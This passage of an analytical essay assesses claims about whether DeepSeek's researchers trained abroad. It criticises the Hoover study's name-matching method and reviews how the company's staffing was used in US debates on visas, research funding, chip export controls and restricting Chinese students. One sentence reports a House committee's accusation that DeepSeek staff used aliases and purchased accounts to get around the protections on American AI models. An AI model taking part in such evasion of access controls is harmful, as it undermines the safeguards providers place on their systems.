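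The test can't be used to correct the Hoover figures. It covered corresponding authors in leading journals, who tend to be more senior than DeepSeek's staff, and it gives no single error rate to apply to the 201.

OpenAlex can also match the right person to the wrong institution. Its article *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98 percent for most academic institutions, but says errors are worse for companies and small institutes. In one case, its software linked a company called Optical Sciences to papers from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona. OpenAlex tells analysts to treat a match as a lead to check by hand, not as proof of a connection. In describing its method, the Hoover study mentions custom scripts but no checks against CVs.

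### Time abroad that leaves no paper

OpenAlex can also miss returnees, because a researcher can spend years abroad without publishing anything. Many master's degrees, for example, consist mostly of courses. Pan's selected publications begin in 2021, after he had finished his master's in Adelaide. If he had gone straight from Adelaide to DeepSeek, he would still have been a returnee, but his papers might well have shown only Chinese affiliations. The same goes for someone who worked at a foreign company that did not publish its research.

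There could be more cases among the 22 of 223 authors for whom the study had no affiliations. Ten of the 22 did have profiles, and Zegart and Johnston think these ten were probably junior. Liang said he hired junior staff, and some of them may have earned a degree abroad.

So the true share of authors with time abroad could be higher or lower than the study's 45 percent. Lower seems more likely, because a search by hand found far fewer cases. Allen looked up 31 DeepSeek researchers, made up of the core contributors to several papers and people who had left, and found where 22 of them had studied. Only Pan and Xingchao Liu had foreign degrees, though Song would be a third if Hong Kong counts. One other had been a visiting student at Stanford. The comparison is rough, since Allen counted degrees while Hoover counted any affiliation, and Allen's sample was small and came mostly from papers later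 than V2, but the gap between 2 in 22 and 45 percent is still large enough to matter.

### The two claims

The narrow claim, that V2's team had no returnees, is unproven but may well be true. Song is the best-documented exception, and he counts only if Hong Kong is overseas. The Hoover study describes Xiaodong Liu and Shiyu Wang, who share their names with V2 authors, as having moved from China to the United States and back. If either is the same person as the V2 author, Liang is wrong. But the study seems to have often found the wrong person, so neither is good evidence without a biography to confirm the match.

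The broad claim that DeepSeek has no returnees or is entirely homegrown has been false since at least July 2024. The weaker claim that nearly all of its researchers studied in China and most never left is probably true.

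## How was DeepSeek's staffing used in US debates on talent and immigration?

Americans used DeepSeek's staffing to argue for at least four policies: admitting and keeping more foreign researchers, improving American schools and research funding, relying less on chip export controls, and restricting Chinese students. These arguments depend on different facts about the company. The argument for keeping foreign researchers applies only if some of DeepSeek's researchers had once lived in America, since the country could not have kept them otherwise. The argument for better schools is strongest if DeepSeek has no returnees.

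Liang's remark about returnees seems to have played little part in US debates on talent and immigration. Americans quoted a different line from his July 2024 interview, in which he said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) used that line to defend export controls at a House hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, also quoted it in an opening statement, according to the South China Morning Post.

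People discussing the staff themselves mostly cited the Hoover study. The Washington Times (2025) covered it two days after it came out. According to a Hoover Institution newsletter, the Wall Street Journal and Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee both used it in July 2025. Others described the team without citing Liang or Hoover.

### What Zegart and Johnston advised

Zegart and Johnston start from the idea that knowledge is now a source of national power, like territory or armies, and that it moves easily because it is in people's heads. They conclude from DeepSeek's staffing that the US can't assume the best people will want to study there and stay, and that export controls and spending on computing power won't solve this problem on their own.

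They briefly recommend that the US compete "much more aggressively" for foreign talent and improve the teaching of science and mathematics in schools, but they name no visa, programme or budget. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, added that the US has more to lose than China if people stop coming, because it still depends heavily on foreign researchers while China relies less and less on foreign training.

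Zegart was more specific in a July podcast by the Hoover Institution (2025). She called school education "a national security crisis" and said that the US ranked 34th in the world in mathematics. She said it had half as many top performers as Canada, relative to population, and a third as many as South Korea. She also wanted more federal money for basic research, closer work with allies, and shared computing power for universities. She said Princeton had bought 300 advanced Nvidia chips in a year when Meta bought 350,000.

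The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update divides the problem into "retention", meaning researchers who train in America and then leave, and "independence", meaning China's growing supply of researchers who never go to America. In September 2026 Johnston and Zegart published a wider report on America's supply of scientists and engineers. Stanford HAI summarises it as a warning that America's advantages over China are narrowing rapidly.

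### Keeping people who trained in America

*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes the most direct argument for keeping Chinese researchers in the US. Its writers accept that many of China's leading AI researchers earned their doctorates at universities such as Stanford and MIT, and conclude that America should stop sending such people home. They blame the rules for F-1 student visas, which admit Chinese doctoral students on the understanding that they will go back after graduating. They write that each one who leaves will help to build "the next DeepSeek".

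DeepSeek is poor evidence for this, even leaving aside the Hoover study's difficulty distinguishing people who share a name. The study looked only at people credited on DeepSeek's papers, nearly all of whom presumably worked for a Chinese company, so it would almost never include a Chinese researcher who trained in America and stayed at Google. The update's finding that 70.3 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China is therefore of little use for estimating how likely Chinese researchers are to leave America.

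The update also reports that how long someone had spent in America did not predict whether they stayed. This finding has the same problem, and only 13 people in the sample had spent five years or more there.

Most Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates, however, were still in the US years later. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, cites National Science Foundation figures showing that 83 percent of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. It gives five-year stay rates of 85 to 95 percent for earlier graduates, although its own chart of five-year rates ranges only from 76 to 84 percent.

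Those figures cover all of science and engineering. For AI, Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cites a 2023 estimate that 47 percent of the world's leading researchers were Chinese, while only 28 percent worked in China. Miller, a historian at Tufts University who is also at the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that around 40 percent of the leading Chinese researchers worked in the US. His other figures suggest a share closer to a third. He says 42 percent of leading researchers worked in the US and 38 percent of those were Chinese, so Chinese researchers in the US made up about 16 percent of the world's total, out of the 47 percent who were Chinese.

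Miller told the Senate that Chinese AI researchers had become much less likely to work in America than a few years earlier. Simon cites research showing that departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures rose from a low level, so most of these scientists could still be staying.

Zizheng Pan, DeepSeek's clearest returnee, is a weak example for advocates of visa reform, because TMTPost described him as choosing to join DeepSeek and mentioned no visa problem. Xingchao Liu, who has a doctorate from Texas, better fits the argument for retaining foreign talent, though it is unclear why he left.

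### Recruiting people who never came

If DeepSeek's staff had all trained in China, no US rule on keeping foreign graduates would have affected the company. Immigration policy could still matter, because the United States could have recruited these people before DeepSeek did.

Miller made this case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. He described brain drain as a deliberate American strategy that brings clever people to American companies and takes them away from rivals. On this view, American companies missed out on every DeepSeek researcher who never left China.

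He also said that DeepSeek's young researchers never left because the pandemic had given them "no opportunity to study abroad". If he is right, the team is homegrown partly because borders were closed, and later graduates may go abroad again. DeepSeek would then be weak evidence that China has become permanently independent of American training.

Miller gives no source for this explanation, which fits only part of the team. The PhD interns Liang mentioned were in their fourth or fifth year in mid-2024, so they would have started in about 2019 or 2020, and many would have applied before the pandemic began. Daya Guo, at Sun Yat-sen University since 2014, had probably also made his choice by then. The explanation fits the new graduates better, since they were choosing in 2021 or 2022.

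A further difficulty, which Miller mentions, is that Chinese authorities reportedly took the passports of some DeepSeek researchers. This suggests that someone in China thought they might leave. Researchers who cannot leave China cannot use an American visa, so recruiters would have to reach people earlier in their careers.

Fist, of the Institute for Progress, an innovation think tank, proposed that federal science agencies map AI talent around the world, ask the heads of publicly funded labs to report outstanding foreign researchers, and keep a secure database of people worth recruiting. His example was Erdal Arıkan, who returned to Turkey after earning a doctorate at MIT and whose work on error-correcting codes later helped Huawei in 5G. Fist presented the plan as something the House science committee could do without immigration reform. That makes it easier to pass, but finding researchers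 achieves little if they can't get visas.

In a paper quoted in The Washington Times, the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, recommended better immigration channels and even a "weaponized brain drain" of China's top AI researchers, provided that their work in America avoided sensitive areas.

These arguments assume that DeepSeek is typical of Chinese AI, which there is good reason to doubt. Because Liang preferred to hire inexperienced people, DeepSeek would have had few returnees even if thousands of researchers had been returning to China. A study of 01.AI, with its founding team of Microsoft and Google veterans, could have led Americans to worry about returnees instead.

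The Stanford Review offers better evidence than one company's staff list that Chinese research has improved nationally. At ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but by 2025 the numbers were almost equal. These counts only show where people did the research. The writers think American training was one cause of the improvement, which is nearly the opposite of what Zegart and Johnston concluded from DeepSeek.

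### Schools, research money and chips

The broad claim is strongest as an argument for spending at home. If China can train researchers this good without American help, America can't count on researchers having to come to it and needs to train more people itself.

But DeepSeek's staffing is weak evidence about schools. The Hoover study traced careers through research papers, which people start publishing at university at the earliest, so it has no information about how the researchers learned mathematics at school. Zegart's figures on American mathematics would be just as worrying if DeepSeek had failed. A child who benefits from better teaching now will not become a researcher for well over a decade.

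DeepSeek's staffing has a closer link to research funding, because the company hired people straight out of university labs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority staff's *When America Pulled Back* (2025) argues for that funding as part of a broader attack on the Trump administration. It criticises a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 66 percent, along with visa restrictions and "crackdowns on international students", and warns that scientists will leave. Its summary reports that 75 percent of US-based scientists were considering leaving, but the figure comes from a poll by the journal *Nature* and covers only those who responded. Those thinking of leaving may well have been more likely to respond.

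Zegart and Johnston argued that export controls don't address talent, not that the controls had failed. According to a summary of their study, American policy focuses too heavily on controls and computing. Fist's position is compatible with theirs. He called the controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China reaching parity in AI, but he also asked for a better way to find talent.

A homegrown team arguably strengthens the case for export controls on chips. DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips, and Liang said chips were what he lacked. If China no longer needs American universities, the United States can't slow it down by limiting access to them, and has more reason to keep limiting access to chips. However, the team's background doesn't settle whether the controls work, because returnees and local graduates need the same hardware.

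### The case for restriction

American policy became more restrictive in 2025, though not consistently. On 28 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August President Trump said the country would let in 600,000 Chinese students. On 19 September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, initially for twelve months. Guidance in October exempted students already in the country who were switching to an H-1B, so the fee was a bigger obstacle to recruiting people from abroad than to keeping graduates.

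DeepSeek can be used to argue for keeping Chinese students out of sensitive fields. People in a good lab learn things they could not learn from its papers, and they take that knowledge with them if they go home. In the Hoover data, the authors with American experience were the most cited, and even long stays did not reliably keep people in America. A government that can take away researchers' passports can also put pressure on graduates abroad. On this view, if America can't be confident that people will stay, it should at least not train them in technologies with military uses.

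Simon, who opposes broad restrictions, says recent debate has treated American universities as accidental training grounds for a competitor. He cites *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China about protecting defence research.

If the broad claim were true and nobody on DeepSeek's staff had trained in America, this argument would fail in DeepSeek's case, because a complete ban on Chinese students would not have slowed the company at all. Even on the Hoover figures, a ban would have affected only about a quarter of the authors, and probably fewer. It also would not have prevented what the Select Committee accused DeepSeek of in April 2025. According to The Washington Times, the committee said that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and dozens of purchased accounts to get around the protections on American models, which would not have required student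 visas.

Restriction also has a downside that Simon thinks its supporters underestimate. If the US turned away 100 Chinese doctoral students and Simon's 83 percent figure applied to them, it would lose about 83 researchers to deny training to 17, some of whom would not have gone back to China anyway. Most of the 100 would presumably study in China instead, so China might end up with more researchers, although less well trained ones. Restriction would benefit the US only if the American training of those 17 were worth more to China than the work of the other 83 is worth to America. This could be true in a few military fields, but it is much less plausible for computer science in general.

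As further evidence, Simon links the rise in departures after 2018 to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to February 2022. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges connected to espionage or intellectual property theft, and 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese ancestry. The link is plausible, but Chinese universities and companies were also becoming more attractive then, so the programme may explain only part of the rise.

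Simon proposes what he calls "smart openness". Education and basic research would be open by default, and science graduates would have a clearer path to permanent residence. The government would screen sensitive projects instead of excluding people by nationality, and advanced chipmaking and military uses of AI would get extra safeguards.

DeepSeek's work is hard to classify under Simon's rules. MLA, for instance, is published, general-purpose research, but it would also make a model in military use cheaper to run. If the rules count such work as basic research, they would leave unrestricted most of what worries supporters of restriction. If they count it as sensitive, they would cover much of what AI students come to America to learn.
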